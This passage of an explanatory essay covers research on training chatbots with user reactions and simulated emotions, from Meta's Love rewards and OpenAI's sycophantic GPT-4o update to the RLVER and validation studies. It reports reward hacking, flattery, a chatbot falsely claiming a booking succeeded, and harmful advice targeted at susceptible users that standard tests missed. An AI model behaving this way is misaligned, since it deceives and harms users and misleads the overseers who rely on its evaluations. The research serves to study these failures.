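In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton questioned whether people should fear such machines, noting that they do not exist yet and asking whether the threat is a property of the machines or something people project onto them. Byrnes answers that Silver and Sutton, in their own chapter, predict future agents' abilities by reasoning about the agents' algorithms, so others can reason about the agents' motives in the same way.

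Silver and Sutton have since founded companies that could build the kind of agents *The Era of Experience* describes, though that proposal is still their clearest public account of how a user's goal might become a reward. Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, which had reportedly raised about a billion dollars in its first funding round, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026). Sutton started Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, and Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes their aim as building agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

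## Chatbots trained on users' reactions

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from users' reports of how satisfied they are. Chatbot companies already collect a rough version of these reports through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and emoji reactions to messages. These reactions cost the company almost nothing and come from the people the chatbot serves. Meta and OpenAI have both used them as reward and published accounts of what went wrong.

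### Meta's "Love" reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a message and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained to predict these hearts. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, so the team built a set of a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts. Unlike the backflip reward model, which learned from comparisons, this one learned from single replies, each labelled as loved or not. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the reply with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

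It also predicted how users would react to whole chatbots. Han and colleagues used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts from real users. But Meta had not trained any of those versions directly on the scores, so the correlation could not show what would happen once a chatbot was trained to raise them.

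To find out, the team trained three new versions with a reward in three parts. A helpfulness model, fitted to annotators' comparisons, had a weight of 0.7, and a safety model had a weight of 0.3. The Love model's weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each model scored replies to its own set of prompts. The helpfulness prompts asked for things like reasoning, the safety prompts tried to draw out harmful answers, and the Love prompts came from ordinary use. For each prompt the chatbot wrote four replies, and training favoured the one with the highest score. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts:

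| Version | Love weight | Change in Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The percentages in the third column look large because hearts are rare. Per million messages, the baseline received about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive one 1,280. The moderate version's gain could be close to nothing, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 7 extra hearts to 187, but the aggressive version's gain is much more certain.

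Han and colleagues report a 16% loss of helpfulness for the aggressive version, but scores learned from comparisons have no natural zero, so a percentage change means little. The gap of 0.25 points is more informative. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. The moderate version's gap of 0.07 corresponds to about 52%.

### "Bye! Sending Love!"

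The new versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful mainly for tone.

The chatbot also learned to say goodbye. People often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version began to sign off with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" when the user wasn't leaving, and it repeatedly said goodbye to one user who typed gibberish. Both Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

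This is reward hacking, and the way Meta combined the rewards may have made it easier. The helpfulness model scored a different set of prompts, so it did not directly affect the score for a needless goodbye in reply to a Love prompt. Han and colleagues suggest counting the Love score only when the reply also scores well for helpfulness.

Another Meta team found the same pattern with thumbs-up reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when polite flattery is common. They also gave a thumbs-up to the chatbot's final answer but not to its clarifying questions, so a model of thumbs-up reactions favoured long answers over questions that might have improved them.

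Nie and colleagues concluded that models predicting user reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They used annotators' preferences as the main reward, and used predicted user reactions only to help select good replies as training examples. The preference-based reward could also fail. A reward model scored the twelfth version's replies higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, but in the live test a measure of how much active users engaged with the chatbot fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

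### Do happy users come back?

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to keep using Meta AI. They counted a user as retained if the person was active between 8 and 14 days after first using the chatbot. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of first-day messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. If half of a group would otherwise have been retained, 8% higher odds would bring that to about 52%.

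The analysis controlled for first-day use of the chatbot, but it doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people stay. People who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often. The aggressive version also raised the rate of hearts by just 0.028 percentage points, far less than 10. Even if the link were causal and held for such small changes, the odds of staying would rise by only about 0.02%.

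People return to a chatbot because it helped, but also out of habit, because their employer expects it or because they are lonely, so a return visit doesn't always mean that the user was satisfied. Users might also return less often if the chatbot solved their problem for good.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's mistake reached far more people. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. By the weekend users were complaining that the model praised them lavishly and inappropriately. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". *Sycophancy* is the usual term for a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't.

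OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

A second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was more specific. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI believed that this reward, combined with other changes, including ones to memory and training data, had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment. It had tested many of the changes separately and found each beneficial.

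OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how an added signal can do this. Suppose the main reward gives a frank reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal gives them 5 and 9. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the frank reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8, even though the main reward still gives the frank reply more points.

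OpenAI said that, besides complimenting users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The model had done well in automated tests, but none of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response.

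That trial was a weaker check than it seemed, because such trials partly rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just added to the training. A model that had learned to please people in the moment would probably do well. The testers' unease came from a different kind of judgement and turned out to be more reliable than the trial.

OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy, block releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics looked good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an early trial for users who wanted to give detailed feedback.

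The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, after reports of psychotic episodes among users, but restored access for paying subscribers when users protested. It later set a retirement date of 13 February 2026. OpenAI cited declining use, although the Wall Street Journal reported that company officials had also found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. By then a judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, mental breakdowns and other harm involving ChatGPT users. One man told the newspaper that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide and that getting rid of it was "evil".

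The lawsuits contain allegations, and neither they nor the grateful user's case can show what thumbs-up training contributed. Still, these cases show that a count of satisfied users reveals little about what a chatbot did for each of them. In 2026 the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reported, in *Egy korszak véget ér*, that OpenAI was increasingly emphasizing that ChatGPT should contradict users when it has good reason to.

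### Treating susceptible users differently

GPT-4o's flattery was so obvious that users complained within days. A chatbot that misled only a few people would be harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this possibility with simulated users, since an experiment on real ones would have been expensive and ethically difficult.

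Training started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. The model talked to users played by another language model, which also rated the replies. These simulated users discussed personal problems, tried to book a ticket, asked for advice on a risky choice or talked about politics. The best-rated and worst-rated conversations became good and bad examples for the next round of training, and the rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising.

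At first every simulated user gave feedback the chatbot could exploit. In the booking task, the tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating when told about it, so the chatbot learned to say it had made the booking. In the therapy task, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted encouragement.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy task more realistic by having most users give sensible feedback. Only 2% were susceptible, meaning that they rewarded harmful encouragement. The background descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. The trained model gave harmful advice to the susceptible users and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. Removing the hints of gullibility did not prevent this targeting, because the model could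 use other differences between the two groups.

A calculation shows why 2% is enough. Suppose susceptible users rate harmful encouragement 1 and good advice 0.2, while everyone else rates them 0 and 0.8. Giving everybody good advice earns an average rating of 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.788. Giving everybody harmful encouragement earns 0.02. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart, and gives harmful encouragement only to susceptible users, earns 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.804, the highest average available. This is only 0.016 more than good advice for everybody earns, but the ratings include no penalty to offset the gain.

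The safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour barely helped, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk people out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original. The added safety examples improved some of these scores without fixing the behaviour, so a developer relying on those scores would have been falsely reassured.

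The researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, so the experiment shows the effect of training on such feedback, but not how common the feedback is. They admit that one of the four tasks, the advice on risky choices, was unrealistic. The conversations were also very short. They reply that a small minority of users rewarding bad advice is enough to produce the result.

There is some evidence that real users do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for ones that might distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average.

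Some users had sent personal messages that Claude wrote for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given before the message was sent can't reflect that regret. But the study mostly measures potential harm, because the researchers usually couldn't see what people did next. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may simply want to hand over decisions.

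### What users know that hired raters don't

Hired raters are an imperfect alternative. They follow a company's guidelines, and Han and colleagues argue that their judgements may not reflect what ordinary users care about. Users also know things that raters cannot, such as whether a complaint letter got a refund. OpenAI still considers the thumbs signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Replacing users with a reward model doesn't remove the risk Sharma and colleagues describe. They tested one that developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes gave a higher score to the more disempowering reply.

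Williams and colleagues point out one advantage of hired raters. The chatbot usually has no information about the rater who will judge its reply, so it cannot adapt to that person's weaknesses. But a user who has just described a bad week has given the chatbot a good deal of information it could adapt to.

One way to keep the benefit of users' knowledge is to read their reactions more carefully. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a system that first asks a language model whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, silence, moving on and thanks for the effort, such as a cheerful "thanks, bye!", don't count. The model scores the attempt only if the verdict is clear, from 0 for wrong to 100 for exactly right.

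Corrections may be more informative than hearts because they show what the user wanted changed. *UPSHIFT* (2026) assumes that a user's corrections make the next reply more satisfying on average, though any one may fail. It looks for a consistent direction across many corrections. Whether a person keeps talking is a weaker sign, since *ThoughtTrace* (2026) found that users mostly extended the conversation after both good and bad reactions to the last reply.

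These methods would help with goodbyes and misread politeness, but not when a user sincerely approves of a reply that does them no good. *Position* (2026), which argues for chatbots that support well-being, makes the same criticism of ordinary RLHF, whose raters also judge replies within a single session. These raters may favour a reply that soothes someone now over one that challenges them and helps later.

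### Satisfaction after several weeks

Experiments that follow people for weeks can test whether early approval lasts. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to chatbots that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warm ones joked, claimed to have feelings and acted like friends. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

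In the first session, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. First-session ratings therefore overstated how much people would like warmth later, although they still preferred the warm chatbots after a month. People did not find the warm chatbots more helpful, and four weeks with them made no measurable difference to emotional or social health.

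Attachment, by contrast, increased. People with warm chatbots felt sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. Across all the chatbots, about 23% of participants showed signs of wanting their chatbot more while liking it less. If that pattern is common, a company that measures long-term satisfaction by how often people return could end up rewarding dependence. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that return rates became the decisive measure of ChatGPT's success during the GPT-4o period.

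*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a harm that users' ratings of the chatbot would not have revealed. The trial had 1,364 participants. Some discussed personal matters every other day for three weeks with a chatbot that agreed with them, a neutral one or one that challenged them, and the rest used no chatbot. Those with the agreeable chatbot consistently felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one, and their feeling of being understood grew over time.

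But they were less satisfied with their social lives away from the chatbot, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They did not spend less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small and based on self-reports, and the researchers had preregistered the measure as exploratory. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the agreeable chatbot.

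Results like these would be hard to turn into a reward. Training needs a score for each reply, but the trial gives only a few figures for each person after many conversations, and nobody can tell which replies affected those figures. Han and colleagues likewise warn that retention is much harder to predict than hearts. A developer could still run such a trial on two finished chatbots before choosing which to release, but someone would have to decide whether feeling better understood by a chatbot is worth being slightly less satisfied with one's friends.

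## Chatbots trained on the emotions of simulated users

Simulated users can give a score after every reply, unlike people in a trial that lasts weeks, and no real person is harmed if the chatbot behaves badly. Williams and colleagues used simulated users to study how training on feedback goes wrong. *RLVER* (reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards), by Wang, Ma and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent (2025), used them to make a chatbot better at comforting people.

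### How a simulated user produces a reward

RLVER takes its simulated users from SAGE, a system for testing chatbots that members of the same Tencent team described in *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). A language model first invents a character from an age, three personality keywords and three things the character might say to friends. It then writes a story about what has gone wrong in the character's life. The story includes an intention the character must not reveal, such as wanting praise or wanting criticism, and rules for which kinds of reply will make the character feel better or worse.

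A language model then plays the character in a conversation with the chatbot. After each reply, this simulator answers a fixed list of questions about what the reply is meant to express, whether it fits the character's goal and hidden intention, what the character would be thinking, and how the character would feel. It then gives a number between −10 and +10, which the program adds to an emotion score that runs from 0 to 100. A high score means the character is enjoying the conversation and wants to take part in it. The simulator then writes the character's next message in a matching mood. The character says goodbye happily if the score reaches 100 and breaks off the conversation if it falls very low.

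The reward for the conversation is the final score divided by 100:

r = e_T / 100

Suppose the simulator plays Mei, who stayed late twice to correct a colleague's slides and got no thanks. She says she wants to talk about it, but her hidden intention is to hear sincere praise. Her score starts at 50. The chatbot suggests that she speak to her manager. This doesn't fit her intention, so the score drops by 6 to 44, and Mei answers curtly that she has already thought of that. The chatbot then says she must be exhausted, which raises the score by 3 to 47. Next, it points out that she caught mistakes nobody else had noticed and gave up two evenings to fix them, when she could have let her colleague take the blame. This adds 9, bringing her score to 56. If the conversation ended there, the reward would be 0.56.

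If Mei had secretly wanted to know what she could have done differently, the same praise might have lowered her score. The chatbot receives only her messages, so it has to infer what she wants from them.

Wang and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios for training and another 100 for testing, with conversations of at most ten turns. The simulated users had eight hidden intentions, in roughly equal numbers. Some users wanted to hear that they were not at fault, and others wanted praise, a listener or deep empathy. The rest, exactly half of the training users, wanted advice, a critical analysis of the problem, an explanation of other people's behaviour or help with self-reflection.

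### What the training changed

The chatbot was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with no special training in emotional support. Wang and colleagues trained it with GRPO and with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older algorithm that limits how far one update can change the model. Some versions also had to write out their reasoning before each reply. These are the results:

| Version | Emotional support | Everyday chat | Maths (MATH500) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
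|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 37.8 | 77.8 | 26.7 |
| PPO | 61.7 | 53.4 | 76.2 | 33.3 |
| PPO with reasoning | 79.2 | 62.1 | 76.6 | 28.0 |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 49.2 | 77.4 | 30.0 |
| GRPO with reasoning | 72.0 | 53.0 | 75.2 | 29.3 |

The first two columns give average final emotion scores. With PPO and reasoning, the share of support conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Mathematics got slightly worse, with about six more wrong answers out of 500, and coding improved slightly.

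On emotional support, the best version came close to the scores of two much larger commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro (82.4) and GPT-4o (79.9). But in everyday chat, which the training did not cover, it scored only 62.1, while both commercial models scored above 80.

During training, the chatbot learned to praise users and respond to feelings they had not stated. It rarely gave advice or analysed the problem. Wang and colleagues regard this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, and note that the little advice it gave by the end tended to raise the score. However, half of the training users had wanted advice, analysis or help with reflection. The simulator may explain the mismatch, because its characters often reacted well to general encouragement even when it did not match their hidden intention.

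Wang and colleagues also built a stricter simulator, whose simulated users revealed less and responded well only to replies that addressed what they wanted. The best chatbot scored 59.6 with these users, almost 20 points lower than with the original ones. A chatbot trained with the stricter users scored only 44.7 with them. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak model seldom pleases such demanding users, so it gets too little reward to learn from.

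### In what sense the reward is verifiable

In mathematics and coding, a reward is called verifiable because a program can check the answer. Wang and colleagues call their reward verifiable because each change in the emotion score comes with written reasoning based on the character's profile and the conversation. An ordinary reward model outputs a number without explaining it. Here, anyone can read why Mei's score fell by 6 and object if the reason contradicts her profile. Wang and colleagues also describe the scores as deterministic, which would mean that the same conversation always gets the same score.

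But Mei is imaginary, so she has no feelings that could settle the objection. A language model generates the score, and repeating the calculation would only show that it generates the same score again. A reply that scores well when DeepSeek-V3 simulates an unhappy woman may not comfort a real one. Even if the score were right about her mood at the end of the conversation, that would be little evidence of whether the conversation helped her.

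By default, DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing. The test used new scenarios but the same judge, so the score of 79.2 partly reflects how well the chatbot had learned which replies that judge scores highly. Wang and colleagues showed that the chatbot did not win higher scores just by writing more, which rules out one common form of reward hacking. In separate ratings by a language model, the chatbot also improved on five skills, including empathy and insight. These results make it less likely that the gains came from exploiting a single flaw in the scoring, but they still rely on a language model to evaluate the replies.

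Wang and colleagues also rely on the earlier validation of SAGE. Zhang, Ma and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.82 between SAGE's emotion scores and the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about how understanding, respectful and sincere a helper is. In counselling, a client can fill it in. For SAGE, DeepSeek-V3 generated the character's private thoughts and emotion scores, then rated how well those thoughts matched twelve statements from the questionnaire. DeepSeek-V3 also rated how natural and attentive the conversations were, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the emotion scores. The two correlations show that the model's judgements are consistent with each other, but not that a client would agree with them.

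Zhang, Ma and colleagues also had other models play the users. Four simulators ranked ten chatbots in much the same order, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94, so the ranking does not depend heavily on DeepSeek-V3. But none of the ten had been trained to improve a simulated user's emotions, and that training could make a simulator's scores less reliable. Meta's model of Love reactions also looked reliable until a chatbot trained on it began saying needless goodbyes.

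For one of the checks, Zhang, Ma and colleagues asked four human annotators whether the user's emotion should rise or fall at 100 points in the conversations, giving them the same information the simulator had. The simulator agreed with an individual annotator 85% of the time on average, while the annotators agreed with each other 79% of the time. This is better evidence than the questionnaire, but it covers only the direction of each change, and the reward also depends on the size. The annotators were also guessing how a character would feel, so the check can't show whether someone in real distress would react as they expect.

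### Which judges a chatbot could exploit

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, object to SAGE because one model both plays the user and scores the conversation. Their team, at a company called NatureSelect, was training a companion chatbot. They used judges instead of simulated emotions: one decided whether a reply sounded human, and another whether it was more empathetic than a reference reply. In the process they compared several designs and found that a judge's accuracy was a poor guide to how well it worked as a reward:

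| Judge | Accuracy on the main test | Accuracy on a second, different test | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, sees only the reply | 90.8% | 90.6% | Severe reward hacking |
| Human-likeness, sees the conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% | Usable |
| Empathy, gives only a score | 98.0% | 78.3% | Replies grew to the maximum length |
| Empathy, reasons in words first | 93.3% | 69.0% | Steady improvement |

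The judge that saw only the reply was excellent at recognising human phrasing, so the chatbot learned to produce human-sounding sentences that ignored the conversation. The empathy judge that gave only a score had learned from examples in which better replies were usually longer, and the chatbot exploited this within a few steps. (The judge that reasoned in words had to pick the better reply in both possible orders to count as correct, which partly explains its lower accuracy.)

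Prompting a leading commercial model to act as the judge did not solve the problem. On the main human-likeness test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were right 42% to 51% of the time. When the team used such a judge to supply the reward, the chatbot's reward kept rising while its replies became stranger.

Two changes made the score-only judge harder to exploit, but they only delayed the hacking. The first was to ask the judge how likely the chatbot's reply was to beat a fixed reference reply, instead of how good the reply was on its own. This delayed the hacking from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. The second was to give a reward of 1 for beating the reference and 0 otherwise. If padding raises a reply's estimated chance of winning from 80% to 90%, a reward equal to that chance goes up, but a win-or-lose reward stays at 1.

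The judge that reasoned in words used both changes, and replies did not grow uncontrollably long. But the team ran it together with the human-likeness judge, which may also have discouraged long, unnatural replies, so the result doesn't show that written reasoning alone kept their length stable.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues tried to avoid SAGE's weakness when they tested the finished chatbot. The model that played the user was not given the scoring criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the conversations. The chatbot succeeded in 14 of 30 difficult conversations, while the model it was built from succeeded in none. However, Gemini had also written the reference replies that the chatbot was trained to beat, so training and testing both still depended on Gemini's judgement.

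### When some users want to hear that they were right

Even a perfect simulator would leave a problem, because some of the users it simulates privately want validation. A chatbot that can't see directly which users these are might learn to identify them from hints, as the one trained by Williams and colleagues did with susceptible users, or it might start telling everyone that they did nothing wrong. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests which happens.

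The experiment used RLVER's scenarios and the same small Qwen model, with GRPO for training and a newer Qwen model playing the users. Only the share of users who secretly wanted validation varied, and it was set to 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%. RLVER's own share is 24.6%, since 66 of its 500 users want to hear they are not at fault and another 57 want praise.

They then tested the trained chatbots on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had found half of the posters at fault. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the poster they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Two language models from different companies labelled the replies, and their labels closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of 150.

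Before training, the chatbot endorsed 34% of the posters at fault. After training without validation-seeking users, it endorsed 34% to 36%. For every 10 percentage points of such users in the mix, endorsement rose about 3 points according to one judge and 4 according to the other. Results varied between runs, but the trend was clear across all ten.

The researchers added requests for honesty to the posts, such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly", but these did little to limit the rise in endorsement of posters who were at fault. In the runs where 24.6% or 50% of the training users wanted validation, endorsement of these posters rose by 11 points with the request and 13 points without it.

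A rise like this could mean that the chatbot had lost the ability to recognise fault, or that it still recognised fault but had become readier to reassure people. Zhang, Xie and colleagues separated these possibilities with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements. Let H be the share of posters not at fault whom the chatbot endorses, and F the share of posters at fault whom it endorses. Then:

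d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The quantity d′ measures how well the chatbot separates the two groups, and c is its threshold for endorsing anyone. A lower c means it endorses more readily.

The untrained chatbot had H = 61% and F = 34%, which gives d′ = 0.69 and c = 0.07. Suppose training raised these shares to 78% and 50%. Then d′ would be 0.77 and c would be −0.39, so the chatbot would separate the groups slightly better while endorsing far more people in both. If training had made it unable to recognise fault, H and F would be equal and d′ would be 0.

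The measured changes were similar to those in this example. Between the mix with no validation-seeking users and the mix with 50%, c fell by 0.46 according to one judge and 0.69 according to the other, while d′ rose by 0.12 and 0.06. The chatbot had lowered its threshold for everyone. One benefit was that it told more of the people who had done nothing wrong that they were not at fault.

### Why the threshold moves

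The theory of averaging over raters with different wishes predicts some compromise, and an invented example shows why it could take this form. Suppose endorsement raises the reward by 0.6 with a user who wants validation, and lowers it by L with any other user. L is small when the fault is slight and large when it is obvious. If a share p of users want validation and the chatbot can't identify them, endorsing pays on average when:

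0.6p > L(1 − p)

The chatbot gains by endorsing when L is below 0.2 if p = 25%, and when L is below 0.6 if p = 50%. As the share grows, the chatbot endorses more serious cases as well as borderline ones, but it still treats the two differently.

The training conversations fit this explanation. The user's opening message revealed little about the hidden intention, and the chatbot rarely challenged users, so it had few chances to learn that a challenge would sometimes earn a higher reward. Even with users who wanted reflection or analysis, endorsement rose from 71% to 92% during training.

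When Zhang, Xie and colleagues told the chatbot each user's goal during training, it endorsed at least 96% of the users who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. Knowing the goal let it give users what they wanted, but its endorsements did not match the facts any more closely than before.

The effect also appeared in chatbots that other teams had released. Five of the six that Zhang, Xie and colleagues could use, including versions of RLVER, were more likely than their base models to endorse posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. The researchers had predicted this for two of the six, but it held for only one of those two. The chatbots differ from their base models in many ways, so this comparison can't isolate the cause as the main experiment does.

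Reddit readers hear only one side of a conflict, but this matters less when comparing the chatbots, because they all answered the same posts and differed only in their training mix. Zhang, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether real users would behave like the simulated ones. They also point out that a developer could easily miss the change, because it barely showed up in standard tests of sycophancy and emotional intelligence.

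### Attempts to correct the reward

Replacing the emotion score with a more neutral judgement did not solve the problem. Zhang, Xie and colleagues tried a reward in which a language model rated the whole conversation without access to the user's profile or emotion score. Increasing the share of validation-seeking users from zero to 50% still raised endorsement of posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty by 13 points, compared with 17 under the original reward. The conversation still included users' pleased or displeased replies, so their hidden wishes probably influenced the ratings anyway.

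The researchers also tried penalising endorsement directly. When they penalised it in conversations with users who wanted reflection or debate, endorsement fell in one run and rose in another. In a third run, it fell in conversations like those used in training but rose by almost 10 points for people who asked for honesty. A penalty that depended on fault worked fully in one run, partly in another and not at all in a third. The researchers recommend neither penalty and suggest checking the mix of users or adding users who reward being challenged. In their results, removing validation-seeking users kept the chatbot at its starting level, but they did not report a test of the second suggestion.

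Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, propose penalising a chatbot for mirroring the user's emotions. They worry that constant validation keeps young people from learning to manage anxiety themselves. Their reward is:

R = R_helpful − λ max(0, similarity − τ)

The similarity compares the emotional tone of the user's message with that of the reply. The paper suggests λ = 0.1 and τ = 0.3 as a theoretical baseline. Suppose a reply that echoes the user's distress has a helpfulness of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.9. The penalty is 0.06, which leaves 0.74. A calmer reply with a helpfulness of 0.75 and a similarity of 0.2 has no penalty, so it scores higher.

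But emotional tone is a doubtful proxy for excessive validation. The penalty would miss a calm "you did nothing wrong" and apply to a reply that shared the user's sadness and then named their mistake. Zhang, Xie and colleagues found many replies that were both warm and candid, which their judges rarely counted as endorsements. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a cold chatbot may drive people away before it can help them, and that validation is standard practice in a crisis.

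Another option is to reward the user's mood alongside something the designer can check. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, trained systems that help users complete a task by searching a database. The program scored a simulated user's emotion after each reply as +1, 0 or −1 and compared it with the emotions that alternative replies would have produced. A separate reward depended on whether the system had completed the task by the end of the conversation, so pleasing the user was not enough. Feng and colleagues report that adding emotion improved task success and users' ratings overall, with mixed effects on the accuracy of what the system said. The method would not work for Mei's conversation about her colleague, which has no result that a program can check.

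## Goals stated in words, from moral rules to "what is best for humanity"

A designer can also describe a good conversation in words and have a language model judge conversations by that description. Researchers have tried to turn even broader goals into rewards, including moral duties and the good of humanity. All of these approaches assume that a reward can express the goal, and mathematicians have studied when that is true.

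### When a reward can express a goal

The *reward hypothesis*, proposed by Richard Sutton, holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of a goal for this to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between outcomes, and an outcome can be a gamble over several possible histories. A reward that depends only on the agent's latest experience can represent these preferences if, and only if, they meet five conditions:

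- *Completeness*: of any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than a gamble between B and C with the same odds.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
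- *Temporal indifference*: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

The factor in the last condition is the discount rate, which Bowling and colleagues allow to vary from step to step. When all five conditions hold, the value u of a history that begins with step t and continues with h is:

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

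John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used the first four conditions in their theory of rational choice. Those four already guarantee that some reward exists, because a designer could reward each step by how much it raises the value of the history so far. But calculating that reward may require remembering everything that has happened, which the fifth condition makes unnecessary.

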